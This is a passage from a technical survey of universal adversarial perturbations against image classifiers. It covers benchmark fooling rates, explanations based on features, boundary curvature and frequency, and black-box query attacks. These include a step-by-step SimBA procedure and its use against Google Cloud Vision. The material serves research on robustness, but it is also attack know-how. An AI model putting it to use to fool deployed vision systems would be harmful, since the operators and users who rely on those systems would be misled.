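| TRM-UAP | 93.53% | 85.32% | 94.30% | 91.35% | 67.46% | 86.39% |

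The paper claims that TSC-UAP has the highest rate on every network, but AT-UAP is slightly ahead on AlexNet and VGG-19. The methods that use data differ little, by at most 2.3 points on average. The data-free method comes much closer to them than earlier data-free methods came to the original algorithm, and it equals DF-UAP on VGG-16. The exception is ResNet-152, where its rate is still more than 22 points below theirs.

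Other researchers have recently tried to make perturbations generalise better to new images and networks. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, combined gradients from small batches within a larger one before each update. Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat this as the previous best method and report higher rates for their own on all five networks. Their comparison used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10 and did not include TSC-UAP, so it does not show whether their method or TSC-UAP is stronger.

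The benchmark leaves little room for improvement. Its five networks date from 2012 to 2015, and the best methods already change more than 97% of the labels on three of them. Newer networks could separate the methods more clearly, but their results are hard to compare. In Kuvshinova and colleagues' tests, the ordinary singular-vector attack fooled ViT on only 26% of images when computed from 256 training images. Ye and colleagues' perturbations did far better on the transformers for which they were computed, so the low rate reflects the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of transformers.

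Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, used evolutionary search, which needs no gradients. The algorithm keeps a population of 50 candidate perturbations. In each generation, it selects those that cause the most errors on 64 images, mixes the pixel values of pairs, and replaces a few values at random. It penalizes candidates whose norm exceeds a limit, which tightens as the search proceeds. The batch of images changes every four generations so that the population doesn't adapt to a single batch.

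After 64 generations, the perturbation reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. An earlier evolutionary method had reduced it to 44.6% after 1,408 generations, with a mean squared pixel change about eight times as large. Without further search, the new perturbation also reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9% and ViT-B/16's from 81.1% to 58.2%.

Shafahi and colleagues had reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 19.8% with gradient ascent, but under a different limit on the perturbation. They limited every pixel change to 10. The evolutionary search limits the overall norm and lets a single value change by up to its standard deviation across the training images, which is nearly 60 for typical photographs. The search also started from random candidates that were already effective. In an example that Wang and colleagues describe, it mostly made the perturbation smaller. The norm fell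 from about 110 in the first generation to 40 in the last, while the misclassification rate rose only from 51.6% to 54.7%. Without a test of random noise at the final norm, it's unclear how much of the final misclassification rate depends on the pattern that the search found.

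## 2018–2026: explaining universal perturbations by the features networks use

From 2018, several researchers explained universal perturbations by what a network learns from its training images. They argued that the directions that fool a network on many images are the ones it uses to tell the classes apart, and that a universal perturbation works by adding evidence for a wrong class in a form people overlook.

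A two-dimensional example shows how this differs from a simple fault in the network. A linear classifier labels images by the sign of $x_1 + 10x_2$, and $x_1$ is 5 in one class and −5 in the other. If $x_2$ is zero in every image, the large weight on it is a fault, because it adds nothing to accuracy and brings the decision boundary within 0.5 of every image, when the boundary could be 5 away. If $x_2$ is instead 0.3 in the first class and −0.3 in the second, the boundary is still only 0.8 away, but the weight is useful because $x_2$ alone identifies the class of every image.

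The two cases have the same classifier and decision boundary, and only the images differ. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the boundary's shape alone whether a vulnerable direction is a fault or a useful feature, and must also examine the images.

### Directions tied to a class

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) adapted the 2017 curvature calculation to run separately for each class. For the class "frog", the method takes images that the network assigns to other classes and uses DeepFool to move each one to the frog boundary. The eigenvectors of the average Hessian at these boundary points are again directions ranked by how the boundary bends along them.

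They then plotted the class scores as an image moves a distance $s$ along one of these directions, $d$. Along the most positively curved directions, the frog score rose for both positive and negative $s$ until it exceeded the other classes' scores. One such direction, for a Network in Network classifier trained on CIFAR-10, looks like a diamond pattern of stripes. The network classified a deer with these stripes faintly added as a frog. Steps along the most negatively curved directions moved frogs out of their class. Flat directions had almost no effect on the scores, even over long distances.

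The curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. Jetley and colleagues therefore approximated the class score as a sum,

$$F_c(x) \approx G(x_d) + H(x_\perp),$$

where $x_d$ is the image's component along $d$ and $x_\perp$ is everything else in the image. Adding $s\,d$ then changes the score by $G(x_d + s) - G(x_d)$, regardless of $x_\perp$. This is why one vector can work on images that have little in common. It also explains dominant labels, which the 2016 algorithm produced without aiming at any class, because each direction pushes images towards a particular class.

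The paper suggests that both signs of a direction have the same effect because useful feature detectors have to ignore the sign of the contrast. A bird, for example, can be darker or lighter than the sky behind it. Handwritten digits in MNIST always have contrast of the same sign, and networks trained on them do not necessarily show this symmetry.

Jetley and colleagues tested whether the networks need these directions for ordinary classification by projecting images onto small subspaces and discarding the rest of each image. When they kept the most curved directions for every class, a relatively small number was often enough to determine the networks' decisions. Keeping only the flattest directions gave the networks much less usable information. The subspaces that preserved accuracy also contained most of the length of perturbations from DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and the universal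 algorithm.

They also restricted DeepFool to each subspace. On MNIST and CIFAR images, the attack needed longer perturbations in subspaces that captured little of the original image than in subspaces where a person could still recognise the object. For ImageNet networks, they replaced the curved directions with the singular vectors of a matrix of DeepFool perturbations. These vectors had given the same pattern of accuracy on the smaller networks.

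They concluded that accuracy and vulnerability go together, so a defence that discards the vulnerable directions must lose accuracy. To test this, they removed fine detail from 2,000 ImageNet images by shrinking and re-enlarging them before passing them to AlexNet. They then attacked this combined system with DeepFool perturbations made for AlexNet alone, at their original length and at several multiples of it.

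| Side of the shrunken image | Accuracy | Fooling rate, original length | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 pixels | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Shrinking images cuts the fooling rate by more than half, with a small loss of accuracy, when the perturbations have their original length. That length is extremely short, and longer perturbations can still fool the network. At a side of 100 pixels, perturbations ten times as long fool it on 88.3% of images, though they are still only about 1.5% of the length of an average image. An attacker who knows about the shrinking can do better by computing perturbations inside the subspace that survives it.

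These experiments show which directions a trained network uses. The claim that robustness must reduce accuracy also requires that a network trained differently would need the same directions, which the experiments do not show. The accuracy tests also use projected images unlike any in the training data, which could lower accuracy for reasons other than missing information.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

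Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, located the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker changes each image as harmfully as the budget allows:

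$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

In the second version of the two-dimensional example, both coordinates have a usefulness of 1 after scaling. With a budget of 1, an attacker can reduce the usefulness of $x_1$ only to 0.8 but that of $x_2$ to about −2.3, so $x_2$ is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so the network learns to use both coordinates.

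To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a new label $t$, chosen at random. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the image as $t$, and put the perturbed image in a new training set with the label $t$. To a person, the new set looks like the old one with wrong labels. They then trained a second network from scratch on this set and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

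In the example, suppose the attacker raises $x_2$ by 1 when the new label is the first class and lowers it by 1 otherwise. The new labels are then unrelated to $x_1$, so a network trained on the new set learns to use the sign of $x_2$. On normal images, this rule is always right if $x_2$ is a useful feature, and no better than guessing if $x_2$ is zero in all of them.

In a harder variant, every image of a class received the same wrong label, so every cat might be labeled a dog. A network that learned the visible content of this training set would misclassify every normal test image.

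| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal images from a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, same wrong label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in normal images and predict their class.

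A further experiment removed such features. For each training image, the researchers took an unrelated image and altered it until a robust network's last hidden layer responded to both images in the same way. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a network with good accuracy on clean images and under attack. When the researchers used an ordinary network to build the images, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training procedure was the same, so the difference must come from the data.

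Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that useful features explain every adversarial perturbation. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that don't transfer between networks and from which no network can learn the classes. They also cite Gabriel Goh's finding that visible features can account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment, because the perturbations slightly alter those features too. This objection is weaker against the harder variant, in which the visible features point to the wrong answer.

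*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether the patterns should be called features. If they were as useful as ordinary image content, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes later results in which non-robust features worked in supervised learning but did poorly in self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, and when transferred to other tasks. Such results would mean the features are useful only for the kind of training that produced them, which is still enough to make an ordinary classifier vulnerable.

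Each perturbation in the relabelling experiment was made for one image and could use whatever features suited that image. If images of a class share a predictive pattern, it seems that adding this pattern to any image should make a network predict that class, which would make the pattern a universal perturbation. However, a universal perturbation can use only features that work on nearly all images.

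### Less to learn from shared perturbations

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) repeated the relabelling experiment with universal perturbations, using a ResNet-18 network and images from ten broad ImageNet classes, such as birds and trucks. The universal and single-image perturbations both came from projected gradient descent, had the same $\ell_2$ budget and aimed at a chosen class. They differed only in whether each had to work on many images or on one.

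A network trained on images with individual perturbations classified 74.5% of normal images correctly. A network trained on images with universal perturbations classified 23.2% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Universal perturbations therefore contain some of the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, but a new network can learn far less from them than from individual perturbations.

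The new network's accuracy declined even at small numbers of images. It was 57.4% when each perturbation had to work on eight images, 34.3% with 16, and 21.8% with 32. Restricting the images to one class or a single breed of dog hardly helped, giving 23.9% and 27.1%, so the variety of the images was not the main problem.

Part of the gap could arise because a training set built from shared perturbations contains fewer distinct patterns. A new network can fit such a set by memorising those exact patterns, without learning the more general feature behind them.

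A second test avoids that difficulty because it involves no training on perturbed images. Park and colleagues applied perturbations made for one ResNet-18 to another ResNet-18 and to a VGG-16, and counted only images that had fooled the first network. For all ten classes, perturbations made for individual images produced the intended class more often than universal perturbations did. If transfer depends on features that different networks share, universal perturbations use fewer of those features than individual ones do.

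This is odd because universal perturbations look more meaningful to people than individual ones do. With the contrast increased, those aimed at animal classes show recognisable heads of dogs, cats and birds. Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches from a perturbation and applied each separately. The patches that most resembled the target class also produced it most often. Universal perturbations still worked to some extent after being shifted by many pixels, while individual perturbations did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight. The recognisable shapes appeared clearly only when a perturbation had to work on about 64 images or more, and such perturbations had lost most of the predictive signal.

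In the study, ordinary training gave the networks 95.7% accuracy on clean images and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training against $\ell_2$ perturbations raised accuracy under attack to 59.8% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 86.7%, a trade-off that Jetley and colleagues predicted.

### When the perturbation outweighs the image

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, fed the perturbation to the network both alone and added to an image. Let $L_a$, $L_b$ and $L_c$ be the vectors of class scores for the image, the perturbation and their sum. The correlation between $L_a$ and $L_c$ measures how much of the network's response to the image survives, and the correlation between $L_b$ and $L_c$ measures how much comes from the perturbation.

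They first checked the method by adding together 1,000 random pairs of ordinary photographs and giving the sums to VGG-19. In 445 cases the predicted class was that of one of the two photographs, and 96% of the time that photograph was the one with the higher correlation. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range, the scores for a photograph and its noisy version had a correlation of 0.91.

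A universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" gave the opposite result. The network's scores for the sum of image and perturbation correlated strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone, and their correlation with its scores for the image alone was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the perturbation contains the dominant features and the image behaves like noise added to it. An untargeted universal perturbation also outweighed the image, but by a smaller margin. The main demonstration uses one photograph and one network, and a supplement covers other cases.

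Perturbations made for a single image behaved differently. When the network received only the perturbation, its scores had little relation to its scores for the perturbed image, much as with noise. Yet the network still misclassified the perturbed image. Such a perturbation forms the features of the wrong class only in combination with its image.

If the image acts only as noise added to the perturbation, an attacker shouldn't need the network's training images. Zhang and colleagues optimised targeted perturbations on other photo datasets, using a loss that raises the target class's score until it exceeds all others by a set amount. They used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10 out of 255 and tested on ImageNet. The rates below average over eight target classes, for perturbations computed on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs for object detection, and Places365, a dataset of scenes.

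| Network | Any change of label, VOC | Target class, VOC | Any change of label, Places365 | Target class, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 88.9% | 46.9% | 90.0% | 42.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 76.7% | 58.9% | 76.4% | 60.0% |
| VGG-16 | 92.2% | 74.7% | 92.1% | 73.4% |
| VGG-19 | 90.5% | 68.8% | 91.5% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.1% | 65.2% | 78.0% | 62.5% |

Perturbations computed on ImageNet itself did only slightly better. For GoogLeNet, they changed 77.7% of labels and produced the target class on 59.9% of images. However, optimising on plain white images or Gaussian noise worked less well than optimising on photographs. The images therefore act as more than noise, since the perturbation has to compete with the kind of structure found in real photographs.

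The sea lion perturbations rarely made other networks predict "sea lion". The one computed on VGG-19 did so for VGG-16 on 44.5% of images, and the one computed on VGG-16 did so for VGG-19 on 13.7%. For every other pair of networks, the rate was below 2%, although the perturbations changed between 35% and 60% of the labels.

This helps explain Park and colleagues' results. A pattern can be a feature in the sense that one network treats it as strong evidence for a class, or in the sense that it predicts the class in natural images, so that learning it can help any network classify accurately. Universal perturbations are clearly features in the first sense, but the low rates of targeted transfer and the 23.2% accuracy after relabelling suggest that they are features in the second sense only to a small degree.

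### Waves and procedural noise

The design of convolutional networks may also produce shared directions. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) argued in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that such networks should be especially sensitive to regular waves of light and dark.

The argument is easiest to follow in one dimension. Take a row of $N$ pixels that wraps around at the ends, and a wave $x_u = e^{2\pi i k u/N}$ that repeats $k$ times along it. A convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, using the same weights $c_j$ everywhere. Applied to the wave, it gives

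$$\sum_j c_j\, x_{u-j} = \Big(\sum_j c_j\, e^{-2\pi i k j/N}\Big)\, x_u.$$

When the input to a convolution is a wave, the output is the same wave multiplied by a constant. Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular, so they are the convolution's singular vectors, and the convolution stretches the wave with the largest constant most. Stacking several convolutions multiplies their constants for each wave, so the stack is still most sensitive to a single wave.

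For example, a filter that subtracts from each pixel the value two places to its left multiplies a wave's amplitude by $2|\sin(2\pi k/N)|$. This factor is zero for uniform brightness and for a pattern that alternates at every pixel, and largest for a wave that repeats every four pixels.

Real networks have nonlinear steps between their convolutions, so this only suggests where to look. Tsuzuku and Sato tried each frequency on a batch of images and kept the one with the highest fooling rate. The search needs only the predicted labels, and it chooses two numbers, the vertical and horizontal frequency, instead of 150,528 pixel values.

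On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10, a single wave fooled four convolutional networks on 51% to 82% of images, compared with 5% to 8% for random noise. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 72% to 96%. Hundreds of frequencies worked, so these networks had hundreds of perpendicular universal directions. The waves did not work on every network. On MNIST, they fooled three of the four networks on less than 1% of digits, even with a budget of 30.

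For ImageNet, the paper uses one frequency for all four networks. It also tests keeping only the sign of the wave, so that every pixel value changes by the maximum amount allowed.

| Perturbation, $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Single wave | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Sign of the wave | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
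| Best of the 2016 perturbations | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |

A single wave is a simple pattern, yet it is nearly as effective as perturbations optimised on thousands of images. The comparison favours the waves, because Tsuzuku and Sato trained their own networks. The 2016 perturbations had to transfer to these networks, whereas the waves' frequency was chosen using them. Tsuzuku and Sato also broke the 2016 perturbations down by frequency and found them concentrated at low and middle frequencies, where the ImageNet networks were most sensitive to single waves.

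The same test mostly found no sensitive frequencies in fully connected networks, where every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Those networks trained on the same images, so the sensitivity cannot come from the data alone. This result is a problem for an explanation based only on predictive patterns in images, unless the fully connected networks failed to learn those patterns.

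Waves can also explain why both signs of a universal direction work, without any assumption about curvature. Subtracting a wave is the same as adding it shifted by half a period. If a network responds to a pattern the same way wherever it appears, and photographs are equally varied everywhere, adding and subtracting the wave should fool it on about the same share of images.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how sensitive differently trained networks are to perturbations at each frequency. They added one wave at a time to the images, with a fixed $\ell_2$ norm and a random sign for each image, and recorded the error rate. Networks with standard training were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some waves raised the error rate on ImageNet above 90%. Adversarial training and training on noisy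 images made CIFAR-10 networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones.

Tsuzuku and Sato had found more isolated sensitive regions on CIFAR-10, but the perturbations differed in size. Yin and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ norm of 4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, while a budget of 10/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm allows an $\ell_2$ norm of at most about 2.2 for these images. A wave with a larger norm can fool a network at frequencies where a smaller one has no effect.

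Yin and colleagues also trained and tested ImageNet networks on images from which they had filtered out most frequencies. Accuracy reached 50% on images with only high frequencies, which looked almost blank to people, and was above 30% on images with only low frequencies, which looked like blobs of colour. These results support the claim that images contain predictive patterns people don't see. They also show that a network trained on different frequencies can find other information to use, which weakens the argument that if one trained network needs certain information, every accurate network must need it too.

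Frequency alone does not determine robustness. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog, expecting it to handle fog better. Its accuracy in the heaviest artificial fog was 46%, compared with 74% for a network without this training.

*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) extended the idea from waves to procedural noise, the textures that graphics programs generate from short formulas to imitate surfaces such as marble or clouds. The attacker needs no gradients and adjusts the formula's few parameters using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next setting to try. The paper reports fooling ImageNet classifiers on up to 98.3% of inputs, the maximum across attacks that include both universal patterns and patterns tuned to individual images. Other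 black-box attacks search for a low-frequency perturbation for each image.

### Features and boundary shape compared

Much of the evidence fits both the feature and curvature accounts, since both predict that images share a small set of vulnerable directions and that random vectors from their span can act as universal perturbations. The two are also hard to separate under Jetley and colleagues' approximation, in which the score has the form $G(x_d) + H(x_\perp)$. Its second derivative along $d$ is then $G''(x_d)$, which does not depend on the rest of the image. If a network uses $d$ as a feature and its response rises in both directions, it will therefore show positive curvature along $d$ for many images at once. The shared curvature at the decision boundary may be a result of the network using such features.

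The curvature theorem relates the length of a universal perturbation to the decision boundary's radius of curvature, a relation that none of the feature experiments addresses. But the theorem doesn't predict which class the network will assign to the perturbed images, whether removing the direction will reduce accuracy, or whether a second network can learn the classes from the perturbations.

Of these experiments, Park and colleagues' relabelling test comes closest to separating the accounts. If curved boundaries were an accident of training with no basis in the data, a network trained on universal perturbations should reach about 10% accuracy on normal images. If universal perturbations consisted of the same predictive features as individual ones, it should reach about 75%. It reached 23.2%, which rules out a pure accident but leaves most of the perturbations' effect unexplained by the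 data. The curvature of the boundary and the structure of convolutions could both explain the rest. Separating them further would require comparing networks that have learned the same features but have differently curved boundaries, which these experiments don't do.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to interference between features stored in superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. For instance, three features in a plane can point 120 degrees apart. Adding one unit of the first then lowers the reading of each of the other two by 0.5, although nothing relevant to them has changed.

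Superposition could produce universal directions, because the network's weights determine how its features overlap, so the overlaps are the same for every image. The resulting interference need not resemble anything in natural images. If it doesn't, a second network would learn little from the perturbations unless its features overlapped in similar ways. That would fit the weak results for universal perturbations better than the strong results for individual ones.

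## 2018–2026: attacks confined to a low-dimensional subspace

Most of the methods described so far need the target network's weights, or a similar network to compute the perturbation on. An attacker targeting a commercial image-labelling service may have neither, and can only send images and read the answers. Queries take time and usually cost money, and the service can limit their number. From 2018, researchers reduced the number of queries by searching for each image's perturbation in a subspace chosen in advance, with far fewer dimensions than the image.

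These black-box attacks differ in how much of the network's output the attacker can see. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the class probabilities. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label, and so can't tell whether a small change to the input helped until the label changes.

### What a gradient costs in queries

An attacker who can see the loss $L$ but not its gradient $g$ can estimate the gradient by finite differences. Changing one pixel value by a small amount $h$ gives one coordinate:

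$$g_i \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x)}{h},$$

where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The whole gradient takes $d+1$ queries, or 150,529 for a 224 by 224 colour image. White-box attacks on an ImageNet network can succeed with as few as 10 gradients, according to Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*. Estimating ten gradients one pixel value at a time would take 1.5 million queries.

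Now suppose the perturbation has to lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace $V$ with orthonormal basis $u_1, \dots, u_k$. The attacker only needs the $k$ differences along these vectors, which take $k+1$ queries and give the projection $P_V g$. With $k = 2{,}352$, ten projected gradients take 23,530 queries.

Restricting the attack to $V$ weakens each step. Let $a = \|P_V g\|_2 / \|g\|_2$ be the share of the gradient's length that lies in $V$. The best small step inside $V$ raises the loss only $a$ times as much as the best step of the same length in the whole space. For a random subspace, $a$ is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is one eighth when $k = 2{,}352$.

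Practical attacks rarely measure every coordinate. They test $n$ random directions, with $n$ much smaller than $d$, and combine the results into a rough gradient that captures about $\sqrt{n/d}$ of the true one's length. If they draw the same number of directions from $V$ instead, they capture about $a\sqrt{n/k}$. When $V$ is itself random, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{n}{k}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}},$$

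exactly what the attacker had before. Reducing the number of dimensions therefore saves nothing by itself. The subspace has to contain more of the gradient than a random one would, and the number of queries needed for an equally good estimate then falls by a factor of about $a^2 d/k$.

In *Prior Convictions* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry treated black-box attacks as a gradient-estimation problem. They proved that a standard least-squares estimator is, in a certain sense, optimal, and that the best attacks of the time were already forms of it. Doing better requires knowing something about the gradient before the first query, and choosing a suitable subspace is one way to use such knowledge.

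### Counting the directions that fool one image

Before these attacks, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tried to measure how many independent directions fool a network at a single image. They looked for the largest set of perpendicular perturbations $r_1, \dots, r_k$, each with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $\epsilon$ and each raising the loss by at least $\gamma$. If the loss is linear near the image, the second requirement is $r_i^\top g \ge \gamma$. Each perturbation must then have a cosine of at least

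$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon\,\|g\|_2}$$

with the gradient. The squared cosines between one vector and a set of perpendicular ones add up to at most 1, so $k\alpha^2 \le 1$ and there can be no more than $1/\alpha^2$ perturbations. An attacker can reach this limit, rounded down, by choosing perpendicular vectors that all make the same angle with the gradient. The paper prints the ratio in $\alpha$ upside down, and its informal remark that a larger $\epsilon$ gives fewer directions repeats the mistake.

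For a flat decision boundary at distance $D$, the required cosine is $D/\epsilon$, so the number of directions is about $(\epsilon/D)^2$. If the attacker's budget $\epsilon$ is five times $D$, there are about 25 directions, and doubling the budget raises this to about 100. The count therefore depends on the attacker's budget as much as on the network.

Tramèr and colleagues didn't know what increase in loss would change the label, so they tried several values of $\gamma$ and kept the set with the most perturbations that fooled the network. On a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, with perturbations limited to a norm of 5, they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions per digit, of which an average of 24.87 also fooled a second, deeper network. The most vulnerable digits had over 200 directions. The limit is large, since a perturbation of norm 5 spread evenly over a digit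 changes every pixel by 18% of the range from black to white.

Random combinations of these directions, scaled to norm 5, also fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. Random vectors can cross a single flat boundary at most half the time, so either the sampling favoured vectors pointing towards the boundary or the perturbations also crossed boundaries with other classes.

Convolutional networks shared far fewer adversarial directions. The same method found an average of 15.18 directions on one such network, of which only 2.24 transferred to another.

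The method builds each of these subspaces around the gradient at a single digit, so each subspace is specific to that digit. The count would be the same even if the subspaces of two digits were perpendicular. A low-dimensional attack needs a fixed subspace that fools the network on most inputs, and an average of 44 directions per input doesn't mean that a 44-dimensional subspace would do this.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a universal direction that does not depend on the input or the network. They took the difference between the average images of two classes, which requires no queries to compute, then added it to images of one class and subtracted it from images of the other. For handwritten 3s and 7s, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 4, this reduced a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less,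 from 99.9% to 76%.

They explained transfer by how close the decision boundaries of different models are. For one pair of MNIST networks, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first, so a slightly longer perturbation was enough to cross both. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, which was still too small to stop a perturbation of norm 5.

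Adversarial perturbations do not always transfer between models, though. In one experiment, researchers altered two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s so that their values had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. A quadratic model can classify the images perfectly from this pattern, but a linear model cannot use it. Both models remained easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one no longer fooled the other.

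### SimBA: one random direction at a time

If many directions lead across the boundary, an attacker may not need to estimate the gradient. Guo, Gardner and colleagues based their SimBA attack on this idea in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). The attack requires the network's probability for the correct class, a step size $\epsilon$, and a set $Q$ of perpendicular unit vectors.

1. Start with $\delta = 0$ and query the probability of the correct class at $x$.
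2. Draw a vector $q$ at random from those in $Q$ not yet used.
3. Query $x + \delta + \epsilon q$. If the probability has fallen, add $\epsilon q$ to $\delta$ and go to step 5.
4. Otherwise query $x + \delta - \epsilon q$. If the probability has fallen, subtract $\epsilon q$ from $\delta$. If neither sign helps, discard $q$.
5. Stop if another class now has the highest probability. Otherwise return to step 2.

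Because the vectors are perpendicular and the attack never reuses one, no step cancels an earlier one. After $T$ successful steps, the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ norm of $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$.

This leads to a trade-off between the number of queries and the size of the perturbation. Suppose the score is linear and a step of size $\epsilon$ in a typical direction lowers it by $\epsilon c$. Lowering it by a total of $s$ takes $T = s/(\epsilon c)$ steps, and the perturbation's length is then $\sqrt{\epsilon s/c}$. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps and makes the perturbation 29% shorter. The linear assumption is reasonable here because the average fall in probability on ResNet-50 was almost proportional to the step size.

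Guo and colleagues tried two choices of $Q$. The first contains pixel values, so each step changes one colour of one pixel. The second contains cosine waves from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which represents an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. With this choice, the attack starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds higher ones only if those run out. For ResNet-50, 98% of the low-frequency waves lowered the probability of the correct class when either added to the image or subtracted from it, compared with 73% of single pixel values, and the waves lowered it by more.

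The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images and a step size of 0.2, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Targeted attacks aimed for a wrong label chosen at random.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Median queries | Average queries | Average $\ell_2$ norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, single pixel values | 944 | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| Any wrong label, cosine waves | 582 | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
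| Chosen label, single pixel values | 7,038 | 7,899 | 9.53 | 100% |
| Chosen label, cosine waves | 4,854 | 8,824 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

The paper's text gives 1,232 rather than 1,283 for the second row. With cosine waves, the typical attack needed fewer queries, but the attack failed on some images. The targeted version still had not succeeded on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries. These images raise its average query count above that of the pixel version, even though its median is lower.

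In the original SimBA results, 1,665 is the average number of queries, but Dohmatob and colleagues cite it as the number of random coordinates the attack perturbs. At the reported 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, 1,665 queries correspond to 1,100 to 1,200 updates. The average perturbation norm of 3.98 suggests fewer, about 396 steps of 0.2. The estimates may differ because a few images need very many steps, which raises the average number of updates more than the average norm. On either estimate, the attack changes less than 1% of the 150,528 pixel values.

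Only the cosine version starts from a small subspace that is the same for every image. The pixel version may draw any of the 150,528 coordinates, and each image ends up with its own random selection, so it is not strictly a low-dimensional attack.

SimBA also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of concepts with their probabilities. It removed an image's top three concepts, as intended, for about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries, which would have cost $7.50 per image at the time. In one example, it replaced labels for camera equipment with labels for guns.

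### Low frequencies

The cosine version of SimBA builds on 2018 work by Guo, Frank and Weinberger, who restricted existing attacks to low frequencies. They expected networks to respond most strongly to slowly varying patterns because these make up most of the content of natural images. Tsuzuku and Sato's experiments with single waves support this for ImageNet networks, which were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies.

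To build the subspace, they kept the lowest $r \times 224$ frequencies in each direction for each of the three colours, where $r$ is a chosen ratio. With $r = 1/8$, this leaves $3 \times 28 \times 28 = 2{,}352$ dimensions, or one sixty-fourth of the total. They then added random noise from subspaces of different sizes to 1,000 images. For a given length, the noise fooled ResNet-50 most often when $r$ was about $1/8$ and least often when it came from the whole image space.

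Next they tested how much larger a perturbation must be when the attacker can't use the other frequencies. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box method that minimises the perturbation's size plus a penalty for failing to change the label. The table shows their average squared errors, converted into relative lengths, beside the growth that the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law predicts for a random subspace of the same dimension.

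| Dimensions | Relative length of the perturbation | Prediction for a random subspace | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2,352 | 1.6 | 8 | 100% |
| 588 | 2.4 | 16 | 95.5% |
| 147 | 2.4 | 32 | 56% |

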